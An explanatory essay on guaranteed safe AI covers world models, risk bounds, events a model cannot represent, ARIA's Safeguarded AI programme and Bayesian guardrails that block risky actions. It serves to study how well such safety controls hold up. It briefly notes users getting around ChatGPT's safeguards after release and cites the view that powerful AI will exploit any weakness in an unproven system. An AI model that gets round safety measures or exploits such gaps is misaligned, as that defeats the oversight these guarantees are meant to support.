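# Events outside a world model's ontology and the limits of quantified AI safety bounds

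## What a computed risk bound says

A risk bound is a calculated upper limit on the probability that a system violates a safety specification, which states precisely what the system must not cause. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants already expect such quantitative evidence. Some AI researchers want developers of advanced AI to be required to show, before deploying a system, that the probability of serious harm is below an agreed threshold. Developers would calculate the bound using a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions may affect the world.

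A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of objects, variables and outcomes that the model can represent, and every model leaves some things out. An event is outside the ontology if it can happen in the world but the model cannot represent it as a distinct outcome. The calculation assigns such an event no probability, so a risk bound of one in a million can be calculated correctly and still leave out the accident that happens. Statisticians and philosophers of science were working on versions of this problem long before anyone proposed to certify an AI system.

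### A power grid with eight possible days

Suppose an AI controller matches supply to demand minute by minute on a regional electricity grid, and its developers have certified that the probability of it causing a blackout is at most one in a million per day. That is no more than one such blackout in about 2,700 years, on average. A simple world model, far smaller than any real one and with invented figures, illustrates where such a bound could come from. Only three things vary from day to day in this model: whether demand is ordinary or high, whether there is a storm, and whether the main transmission line holds or trips.

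An outcome is one way the day could go, described as fully as the model can, such as high demand, a storm, and a line trip. The three variables have two options each, so there are eight outcomes, which together form the sample space. An event is any collection of outcomes. For example, "the line trips" is the event containing the four outcomes in which the line trips.

Now the probabilities. Demand is high on one day in ten, whatever the weather, and a storm comes on one day in a hundred. During a storm the line trips with probability one in a thousand, whatever the demand. This last figure is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another occurs. On calm days the developers set the probability of a trip to zero. They then prove that the controller keeps the lights on in every outcome except the worst one, where demand is high, a storm hits and the line trips.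 For that outcome they have no proof, so they assume a blackout every time:

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

That is the risk bound, which is an upper limit rather than a forecast because the controller might save the grid on some of those bad days.

Six of the eight outcomes have positive probability, and these six are the model's support. The other two, in which the line trips in calm weather, are in the sample space but not the support. The model can represent such a day, but its makers set the probability to zero. An engineer who has seen a line trip in calm weather can object and change that figure. Now suppose a manufacturer sends out a faulty software update that makes tens of thousands of home batteries start charging in the same second. The model has no variable for batteries, so its eight outcomes don't distinguish that day from an ordinary one, and the engineer has no probability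 to correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the fullest statement of the proposal. It starts from the premise that testing alone cannot support a strong guarantee. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. Even a good test record is reliable only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without human intervention, one may infer a low failure rate, but that inference can fail once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The paper compares this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers with a deeper theory of structures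 later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in that model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification. For the grid, the world model covers demand, weather and power lines; the specification limits the daily probability of a blackout; and the verifier supplies the proof and the multiplication.

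In symbols, let *S* be the set of states the world can be in, *A* the set of actions open to the system and *O* the set of observations it can receive. A world model is then a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*))

Here Δ(*O* × *S*) is the set of all probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and 𝒫 means that the model may return a set of these distributions where its makers cannot settle on one. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of controller and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. Someone has to fix *S* before any of these steps.

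Dalrymple and colleagues add three criteria to the definition. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model. The world model should cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, if feasible, allow too many possibilities rather than too few. Because the verifier takes the world model as its input, it can establish that the guarantee follows from the model but not that the model covers everything it should.

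The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and check the whole proof. At level 9 the verifier yields a "sound" bound, which means that the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated value. Where a formal proof puts that probability at zero, the paper adds that this is relative to the world model. A bound on the probability of a blackout on the actual grid also needs the coverage requirement, which someone has to argue for separately.

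World models have a ranking of their own, by how much safety each approach would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and in the way the developers built the system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
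- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physics. A sound abstraction is a simplified model whose possible behaviours cover every behaviour of the detailed system.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

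Level 5 would remove the problem of missing outcomes, but few useful properties hold in every possible world, and "no blackouts" is not one of them. According to the paper, developers will probably mix levels, with the strictest treatment for things like sensors and weaker models for social phenomena. Even level 4 depends on some facts that physics alone doesn't supply. The paper gives the example of a molecule's toxicity to people, which a perfect theory of physics could not determine without observations of human cells. The software inside home batteries would also have to be learned from observation.

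The paper gives three replies to the objection that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system dangerous enough to carry out elaborate plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. Third, any approach to safety rests on assumptions that might be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

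The last reply is the best of them. It works well for the line's trip rate, which an auditor can find in the model and dispute. It works much less well for the batteries, which were left out because nobody thought about them, not because someone assumed they were harmless. The auditor would have to notice that they were missing. The reply about dangerous systems is also weaker than it seems, because even if a powerful AI can model the world accurately, the people certifying it may not have a model as good. Whether it helps to include uncertainty about the model depends on which kind of uncertainty is included.

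### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main public programme built on this idea belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which advanced AI would help people build a "gatekeeper", a system that predicts the consequences of another AI's actions in some application and keeps that AI within agreed limits. The plan's list of possible demonstrations began with balancing electricity grids.

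Dalrymple wanted the programme to create a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which experts and AI assistants could write many different models, much as astronomers and epidemiologists both use differential equations. The thesis glosses an ontology as a list of the kinds of entities in the world and their possible relationships, and the programme was not meant to fix one. A common framework makes it easier to add batteries to a grid model once somebody has thought of them, but each finished model still has its own ontology, which can leave outcomes out. The plan also steered early demonstrations towards problems that are "known in principle", where scientists broadly agree on how the system works and the difficulty is mostly its number of parts. That is a sensible way to choose a first project, but success there would reveal little about domains where the important variables are still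 unknown.

ARIA has since changed the programme's course, stopping the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning when it was about to choose one. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the needed capabilities would arrive soon without that team's work, and that the selection would more likely than not end with no winner.

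Nora Ammann, the new programme director, set out the revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million to open-source tooling that lets large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann also judged that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and the programme turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

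According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview page, the agency is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million of the programme's £59 million. It has dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, though the teams it had already funded will finish their work. A further cybersecurity call is open on a rolling basis. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks applicants for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot do, so it serves as the world model here and can also have gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

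A certified grid controller is therefore a later goal. Ammann still lists grid balancing among the intended uses, but concedes that it may be impossible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The hope in the thesis is to use learned certificates instead. These are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check, and the existence of one implies that the desired property holds. The thesis also includes software that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model.

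The theoretical work is unfinished as well. A single framework for both "Bayesian" and "Knightian" uncertainty is still a goal in the 2026 thesis, as it was in its predecessor. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams working on how to represent different sources of uncertainty, some as active and others as closed.

### Chance, unknown rates and missing outcomes

The grid developers can be ignorant in three ways. First, they may know that the line trips in one storm out of a thousand but not whether it will trip tonight. The bound of one in a million already accounts for this kind of uncertainty, which is chance within a known model.

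They may also be unsure of the rate. Perhaps the records of past storms fit a rate of one in a thousand and a rate of one in two hundred about equally well. A Bayesian, who expresses uncertainty as probabilities, could give the two rates equal weight and average them. The bound then rises to three in a million, and the certificate no longer holds. This uncertainty about the model's parameters can seriously weaken a safety claim, but the developers know what they are unsure about and can include it in their calculation.

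The model does not include the faulty battery update as a possible outcome, so no weighting of the two trip rates can account for it, and neither can better storm records. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) discusses the same problem for self-driving cars and similar machines, which operate in what it calls an open context, an environment that nobody can specify completely. Some conditions in such an environment were unknown, or even unknowable, when engineers designed the system, and new ones keep appearing as the environment changes. The resulting gaps in the specification are called "ontological" uncertainty.

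People often call this Knightian uncertainty too, which is not quite what Frank Knight meant. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist kept the word "risk" for cases where one can work out a probability, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from long records of similar cases, as with fire insurance. "Uncertainty" was for situations so singular that no such calculation has a sound basis. A manufacturer wondering whether to enlarge a factory is in that position. The manufacturer can picture the new capacity selling out or standing idle, and lacks only a defensible probability for each. Later writers stretched the term to cover events that nobody had conceived of. (Whether even Knight's own version differs from ordinary probability is a matter of dispute.)

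The guaranteed safe AI literature mostly stays close to the older meaning. Dalrymple equates Knightian uncertainty with nondeterminism, where a model allows several possibilities without weighting them, and the formal definition of a world model allows this by letting *m* return a set of distributions. In the grid example, the developers would not weight the two trip rates and would require the guarantee to hold for both. The higher rate would then determine the bound, which becomes five in a million. This is more cautious than averaging, but every distribution in the set still ranges over the same observations and states, none of which include the batteries.

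In computer science, the closed-world assumption treats anything not on a list as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The grid developers got their figure of one in a million by making the closed-world assumption, treating their eight kinds of day as the only kinds there are.

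## How an event comes to have no probability, and why the model cannot supply it

The closed-world assumption can go wrong in several ways. Some omissions show up in records the grid developers already keep, while others leave no trace until the lights go out. A slightly richer model makes this easier to see. Suppose the developers stop sorting days into ordinary and high demand and record each day's peak demand in megawatts. The highest peak in their records is 580, so they fit a curve to the data and end it at 600. They also have a proof that the controller keeps the lights on whenever the line holds. (These figures are invented too.)

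### Three days the developers did not allow for

One summer a heatwave pushes demand to 630 megawatts. The model can represent that number, but the curve stops at 600 and every higher value has probability zero. The event is in the sample space but outside the support, like a line trip in calm weather.

The faulty update then makes 40,000 home batteries start charging in the same second at 5 kilowatts each. Demand jumps by 200 megawatts, from 350 to 550. The developers have seen many days that peaked at 550. Their model has a variable for peak demand but none for how fast demand rises or for the batteries' software. They would classify the day as "550 megawatts, no storm, line holds", a case in which they have proved that nothing goes wrong. They cannot express the event "a firmware fault hit all the batteries at once" in the model's terms.

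The other day involves the transmission line. The state "line holds" covers both a line in good repair and one with a corroded joint that stays connected but delivers half its usual power. The developers gave the line a variable, but with too few values. The proof treats both conditions as the same safe state, so an evening blackout caused by the bad joint has no probability of its own.

The battery fault and the corroded joint are mathematically alike, because each is part of an outcome and the model gives probabilities only to whole outcomes. But a person could find the corroded joint more easily, since a reviewer who reads "line holds" can ask what that includes, while nothing in the model would prompt a question about batteries.

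The demand spike is the easiest of these to detect. A single meter reading of 630 megawatts refutes the model, because the model assigned it probability zero, and the reading is in a format the developers already use. Peaks above 600 megawatts in a neighbouring region might warn them sooner.

Trip records might reveal the corroded joint. A model that treats every storm as an independent one-in-a-thousand chance predicts that trips will be scattered at random over the years. But damage persists from one storm to the next, so a deteriorating line would tend to trip in clusters, which a statistical test can detect even if nobody has inspected the joint. The test would show that "line holds" leaves out something relevant, and a temperature sensor on the line could then identify it. By contrast, no amount of past data on demand, weather and line trips would have revealed the battery fault, because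 it affected none of them until it occurred. The useful evidence was in the manufacturer's records of how many units receive an update at once, and somebody would have had to think of looking there.

The demand curve breaks a rule that philosophers call regularity, which requires giving positive probability to everything that is possible. In *Staying Regular?*, a set of lecture slides, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that it can be rational to violate this rule in either of two ways, by giving a possibility probability zero or by giving it no probability at all. For example, if someone throws a dart at random at the line from 0 to 1, each exact point has probability zero, yet the dart lands on one of them. When probabilities are real numbers, any sample space with uncountably many outcomes must contain some with probability zero.

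The dart example shows that a probability of zero is not always a mistake. A peak demand of exactly 412.0837... megawatts, specified to infinitely many decimal places, also has probability zero, which is harmless because every range around it has positive probability. The cut-off at 600 megawatts, however, assigns probability zero to a whole range of demands, and the developers can fix this by extending the curve.

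But they have to do this by hand. In standard Bayesian learning, the new probability of *X* after learning *E* is the old probability of *X* and *E* together, divided by the old probability of *E*. If *X* started with probability zero, the numerator is zero and no evidence can raise the probability of *X*. If *E* had probability zero, like the reading of 630 megawatts, the rule requires dividing by zero. Hájek points out that the rule also fails if *E* had no probability, because then there is nothing to divide by.

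Hájek pictures regularity as a Venn diagram covered in mud with no bald spots, where the mud is probability. Extending the demand curve gives positive probability to an event that was already in the diagram but had zero probability. The battery fault is not in the diagram, and a rule for distributing probability over the diagram does not determine which events the developers should include in it.

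### Why the model cannot supply the missing probability

Perhaps the developers could work out from the model itself how likely the outside events are. A short argument shows that they cannot.

Let *S* now stand for the sample space and *P* for the model's probability distribution on it. The developers have certified that *P*(harm) ≤ *ε*, which for the grid is one in a million. Let *U* be a set of further outcomes, none of them in *S*, such as days on which a firmware fault strikes. Pick any number *u* between 0 and 1 and any distribution *Q* over *U*. Then define a wider distribution, which gives each event *E* in the combined space the probability

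*P*ᵤ(*E*) = (1 − *u*) · *P*(*E* ∩ *S*) + *u* · *Q*(*E* ∩ *U*)

This works like a biased coin toss. With probability 1 − *u* the coin comes up "inside" and the day is drawn from the old model. Otherwise the day is drawn from *Q*. The result is a valid probability distribution that gives *U* the probability *u*. If *u* is less than 1, conditioning on the day being in *S* gives exactly the old model's probabilities.

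So the same *P* fits inside a wider distribution for every value of *u*. Suppose a formula takes *P* as its input and returns an upper limit of 0.3 on *u*. It would also return 0.3 when *u* = 0.5, because that wider distribution contains the same *P*, and the limit would be wrong. Any other limit below 1 would also be wrong for some value of *u*.

The total probability of harm, counting harmful outcomes in *U* as well, is

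*P*ᵤ(harm) = (1 − *u*) · *P*(harm) + *u* · *Q*(harm) ≤ (1 − *u*)*ε* + *u*

The two sides are equal when *P*(harm) is exactly *ε* and every outside event is harmful. The developers may doubt that every outside event is harmful, but they cannot lower the limit without evidence about those events, which *P* does not contain.

For the battery day, this way of counting requires *S* to mean days on which nothing outside the model interferes. The corroded joint suggests another way, which keeps every day inside the existing outcomes and splits each outcome into a version with the hidden problem and a version without it. The model fixes the probability of the whole outcome but not how it divides, so it still doesn't constrain *u*. The limit becomes *ε* + *u*, because the hidden problem might occur only on days counted as safe in the proof. The difference from the earlier limit is negligible when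 *ε* and *u* are small.

Suppose a regulator wants the total probability of harm to be at most *τ*. Rearranging the first inequality shows that the certificate achieves this for certain only if

*u* ≤ (*τ* − *ε*) / (1 − *ε*)

The grid developers' bound was exactly one in a million, the same as the regulator's threshold. Events inside the model therefore use up the whole allowance, and the certificate meets the target only if *u* is zero. A proof that cut *ε* to one in a billion would free almost all of the allowance for events outside the model. Improving the proof further would achieve very little, because the overall limit can never fall below *u*.

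Dalrymple and colleagues do a calculation of this kind in a footnote. They suppose that a system provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, and that there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most *u* per step (they write *ε*). The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *u*)ⁿ. For a single step, this is the inequality above with a certified risk of zero. Over many steps, small errors add up, and an error rate of one in a million per minute lowers the guarantee for a full year to about 59%. They have to assume the error rate, because no analysis of the model would produce it.

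None of this implies that *u* is large. Evidence about *u* has to come from outside *P*, for example from a grid's operating history or the judgement of experienced engineers.

### Counting harm whatever its cause

The developers could respond by writing the specification more broadly. If it forbids blackouts from any cause, a blackout due to batteries violates it even if the developers didn't foresee the batteries.

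Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that uses a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are exogenous, meaning factors outside the model determine their values. Each of the others has an equation that computes its value from its causes. The definition adds an outcome variable, a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

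On the battery day, the controller shuts down a gas plant at noon to save fuel, the batteries start charging at one o'clock, and the city goes dark. The lights would have stayed on if the plant had kept running. By the definition, the controller's decision caused harm, because the outcome is worse than the default and an alternative would have been better. That seems right, and applying the definition requires no reference to batteries.

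To calculate the probability of such harm in advance, the developers need an equation that computes "blackout" from its causes. Their equation includes only demand, storms, the line and the controller's actions. For the battery day, it predicts no blackout whether or not the gas plant is running. The resulting probability therefore counts only blackouts from causes in the equation, even though "blackout" means one from any cause.

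The developers could add an exogenous variable called "anything else that causes a blackout", which would make the list logically complete. But they would still have to give this variable a probability, which is the same quantity as *u*, and they would have to choose it rather than calculate it. The paper presents its definition as a starting point and says that implementing it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

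### Models that cover more than they name

A better response is that a model can cover events without naming them. Suppose the developers allow demand to jump by up to 250 megawatts in any second, for any reason, and prove that the controller copes. The proof then covers the battery fault, even though nobody thought of it. It also covers a cyberattack on electric-car chargers, or anything else, that raises demand by no more than 250 megawatts in a second.

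This is the idea behind a sound abstraction, which Dalrymple and colleagues define precisely. Start with the detailed system, which has a set of states *X* and a rule *f* that gives, for each state, the probabilities of the next one. For the grid, a state in *X* would fix every physical detail, down to the code in each battery. The simplified system has its own, smaller set of states and its own rule *g*. A relation *a* links the two by listing, for each detailed state, the simplified states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

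*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

where one reads each side from left to right and ⪯ means, roughly, "is covered by". The left side runs the detailed system for one step and then describes the result in simplified terms. The right side describes the starting state first and then runs the simplified system. Soundness requires that whatever can come out on the left is also allowed on the right.

The developers' earlier model fails this test on the battery day. On the left side, the batteries start charging and cause a blackout. On the right side, the starting state is "350 megawatts, no storm, line holds", and the lights stay on. With the allowance for sudden jumps, the right side includes a jump of 200 megawatts and so covers what happens.

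If an abstraction is sound for the real grid, it leaves out nothing relevant, so *u* is zero and the total risk is at most *ε*. This response is valid, but it only helps if one can establish that the abstraction is sound.

A proof of soundness compares *g* with *f*, and both are mathematical objects. Someone has to write *f* down, and the proof does not show that *f* describes the actual grid. The most ambitious option is to take *f* from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that effects of quantum gravity, for instance, appear irrelevant to present AI systems. They propose that the specification also require the system to stay within the domains where the theories are known to hold. This is reasonable, and undiscovered physics is unlikely to cause a blackout.

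Physics alone doesn't determine what code runs in the batteries or whether someone is digging next to a buried cable. The developers can measure such things and risk overlooking one, or they can allow for every arrangement that physics permits. The second option is safe but nearly useless, because no affordable reserve covers every such arrangement. An allowance of 250 megawatts already forces the controller to hold reserves equal to more than 40% of the highest peak on record, and if the number of batteries doubles, they can produce a jump of 400 megawatts. As the developers widen the model, the certified probability of a blackout climbs towards one. They have to stop at some point, and "no jump will exceed 250 megawatts" is then a claim about the real grid that could be false.

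Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, bases the defence mainly on this kind of model. A model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and accuracy is what a safety guarantee needs. In the post's biological example, one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. It would be enough to check every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pairing could help it get in. Because this check is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

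This shows how much a cautious model can leave out, and is a serious answer to the claim that a guarantee needs a perfect simulation. But the guarantee covers only one route to one kind of harm, so a virus that kills wheat could pass the check.

The post's table-tennis example is weaker. Google DeepMind trained a robot to play in simulation, where the contact between the paddle's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to model. Its researchers approximated the contact with three extra springs, and the robot became good enough to win matches against people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The example is therefore evidence that rough models can be very useful, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that sound models are achievable.

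### Requiring safety in every possible world

A specification that holds in every possible world, the top level in the ranking of world models, leaves no event outside the model, but developers can then prove things mostly about the system's own inputs and outputs. They could prove that the controller never orders two power stations to shut down in the same minute, whatever readings its sensors send it. That proof holds in every world where the hardware runs the program correctly. But for any sequence of commands, including no commands at all, there is a possible world in which a blackout follows, so the worst-case probability of a blackout over all possible worlds is 1 for every controller. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that they want a world model because, without one, developers can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, while people often care about how outputs relate to outcomes.

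Guarantees about outputs are still worth having. A limit on how quickly the controller can change its commands might prevent many accidents whose causes nobody has thought of. But arguing that the limit makes blackouts less likely requires knowledge of actual grids, and therefore a world model again.

### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, one of the best-known critics of guaranteed safe AI, raised a broader version of the problem in a 2024 essay. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any guarantee would concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples, quoted by Ammann, is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to guarantee that the program would not fail because of bugs in its code. This did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or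 even that a defective transistor would not stop the program from running. Like the batteries in the grid example, the transistor was outside what the proof covered.

Dickson also mistakenly took the proponents to be promising failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe correctly replied that the framework does not depend on a zero failure rate and that a specification may itself refer to probabilities of harm. The main problem remains, however, because the extension argument works for any *ε*. If a proof brings *ε* down to zero, the limit on total risk is *u*.

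The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* comes closer to the question of missing events. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and does not oppose formal methods in general, objects that reality is "partially unknown" as well as complicated. For example, a proposal to verify that synthetic DNA is safe for humans faces the problem that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does. Splitting the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier therefore just moves it, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

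Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, responded to the talk in a comment under Ammann's post. He thinks Hatfield-Dodds has the implication backwards. The claim, he says, is that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weaknesses it has, not that formal verification makes safety easy. On this view a proof is necessary, but the extension argument is about whether a proof is sufficient.

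Omohundro responds to the point about an unknown reality by arguing that engineers are designing systems, and that every branch of engineering has found models and design rules that simplify its part of the world enough to work with. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips behave. Security requires a model of the attacker, and if the attacker can use only digital channels, proofs about software are enough. For DNA synthesis, a biosafety board could draw up a list of approved sequences, and the synthesis machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else, so nobody would have to predict which sequences are harmful.

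Engineers can sometimes change the world to fit the model, which scientists studying nature cannot do. A grid operator with the authority could require manufacturers to stagger their updates, which would make a simultaneous surge in charging much less likely. The approved list works in a similar way, by restricting what the machine does instead of trying to foresee everything that might go wrong. But the board still needs to know which sequences are safe, and it might approve one with a danger it doesn't know about. An attacker outside the assumed class is also an event outside the model. Engineers learned some of their design rules from bridges that collapsed.

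In a comment under the post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible", and said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. He also complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, but about powerful near-future AI when discussing importance.

Ammann says the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids. It is less suitable where individual people's actions matter, unless something like the law of large numbers lets one average over them. The battery fault shows how such averaging can fail even in a well-understood domain. If each of the 40,000 batteries charged independently a tenth of the time, about 4,000 would be charging at any moment, with a standard deviation of 60. All of them charging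 at once would be 600 standard deviations above the average. A modeller who included the batteries and treated them as independent would have had good reason to ignore that possibility, but one shared update would remove the independence and make the averaging invalid.

Ammann also responds to an objection about novelty from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who wrote that safety in an open world "cannot be proved" because a proof would require perfectly quantifying what one does not know. Ammann replies that developers can specify which states the system may enter without defining safety in full, or can require only that it stay in states from which a backup controller could recover. Both approaches make the specification easier to write, but they depend on a given set of states, and that set may not distinguish a novel event from ordinary conditions.

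The last and most general reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues make and Ammann repeats, is that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no approach can ensure it. They call the objection from complexity "fully general", meaning it would count equally against any other approach.

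This is often a fair answer to critics who prefer another method. Threat modelling also produces a list, and the batteries could be missing from it too. A commenter on Ammann's post who works on guaranteed safe AI described a further advantage of a world model. If each component comes with a guarantee, the remaining error is confined to the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and what people want. An engineer who trusts *ε* can devote all remaining effort to *u*.

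The reply does not make the certified number the probability of a blackout. A regulator who compares *ε* with a legal threshold needs to know about *u* whether or not a rival method would have done better. Making assumptions explicit doesn't help with this either. The developers can print "nothing outside this model can cause a blackout" at the top of the certificate, but a reviewer cannot check a claim about things that nobody has listed.

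The objection also does not count equally against every approach, because approaches depend on different assumptions. If the developers run the controller on the real grid for a year under close supervision, it will encounter the actual batteries and corroded joint, whether or not anyone has thought of them. The trial depends on next year resembling this one, and no trial could be long enough to establish a risk of one in a million per day. But because a supervised trial does not depend on a list of outcomes, it can reveal a problem that the proof cannot, such as a small surge from a few hundred batteries updating together, months before the update that reaches all 40,000.

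## Bounds that hedge over many world models

If one world model leaves out the batteries, perhaps another includes them. A system could keep a long list of candidate models, weigh each by how well it has predicted the data so far, and refuse any action that looks too dangerous under even one model that remains plausible. This is an improvement on trusting a single model, but the theorems about how well it works all assume what statisticians call realizability, which means that the true description of the world is on the list.

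### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) present the version closest to guaranteed safe AI. They imagine a committee whose members hold theories of the world that all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote the member who is right. If it instead acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the true probability.

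In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so the system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it. After some data, the posterior probability of theory *i* is

*P*(*i* | data) = *P*(*i*) · *P*ᵢ(data) / Σⱼ *P*(*j*) · *P*ⱼ(data)

where *P*ᵢ(data) is the probability that theory *i* gives to those data. The list can be infinite, but it has to be countable, which means that one can number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on.

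The system can't act on the worst case over the whole list, because a long list will usually contain some absurd theory under which disaster is certain. It has to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one, but chance can make the true one look implausible. If the line really trips in one storm out of two hundred, a few decades with unusually few trips will make one in a thousand look like the better theory. The central result is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the posterior of the true theory never falls below *δ* times its prior, however long the system runs. For example, with *δ* = 0.05, a true theory that starts at 10% has at least a 95% chance of never dropping below 0.5%.

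The proof is short. Let *t* be the true theory, and consider 1/*P*(*t* | data), which goes up when the true theory loses credibility. After one more observation *z*, its value is

Σⱼ *P*(*j*) · *P*ⱼ(*z*) / (*P*(*t*) · *P*ₜ(*z*))

where *P*(*j*) and *P*(*t*) are now the probabilities just before the observation. To find the average, multiply by the true probability of *z*, which is *P*ₜ(*z*), and add up over every possible *z*. The two factors of *P*ₜ(*z*) cancel, and what remains adds up to at most 1/*P*(*t*), the value before the observation. So the quantity never rises on average. By an inequality due to the mathematician Jean Ville, a positive quantity of this kind has at most a chance of *δ* of ever reaching 1/*δ* times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share that doesn't rise on average had more than a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty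 times its price, one could make money on average by buying it and selling at that point.

To bound the probability of harm, the system ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If *α* is less than *δ* · *P*(*t*), where *P*(*t*) is the original prior of the true theory *t*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory stays in this plausible set forever. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true probability of harm. A guardrail, a component that checks each proposed action, can block any action for which that maximum exceeds a threshold. The bound holds even if the data are not independent and depend on the system's past actions.

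Suppose the grid developers have three theories with a prior of one third each and choose *δ* = 5%, so that *α* can be just under 1.7%. Some years later the posteriors are 90%, 9% and 1%. The theories give a certain command a one in a million, one in ten thousand and one in a thousand chance, respectively, of causing a blackout. The system drops the third theory and keeps the others, so its bound is one in ten thousand. A plain average over all three gives about one in fifty thousand. If the dropped theory is true, the bound is too low by a factor of ten, but a true theory with a prior of one third has at most a 3% chance of ever falling to 1%.

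If all theories have equal priors, the developers know the true theory's prior, *P*(*t*). Otherwise, they would have to know which theory is true to know *P*(*t*). Nobody knows that in general, so choosing *α* involves guessing *P*(*t*).

A stronger result holds when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to 100%, and after enough observations a single cautious theory supplies the bound. But the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and Bengio and colleagues themselves call the independence assumption unrealistic.

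### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features visible to the player. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. Each reward is this average plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 turns. The player favours arms with high expected rewards, but high rewards cause explosions, so profit conflicts with safety.

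The experiment used 10,000 games to compare several guardrails, each of which blocked any arm whose estimated chance of explosion was above a threshold. A "cheating" guardrail had access to the hidden string. A second averaged the chance of explosion over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. The cautious guardrail used the harm bound, with various values of *α*. Another was based on the result for independent data, although the data in this game are not independent.

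At strict thresholds, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions. Even with this guardrail, the player lost many games at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns compounds to a total risk of about 93%. The cautious guardrail depended heavily on *α*. It rarely blocked anything when *α* was near 1, and the player often died. With *α* near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the player survived but earned very little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The guardrail for independent data was about as conservative as the cautious one with a low *α*.

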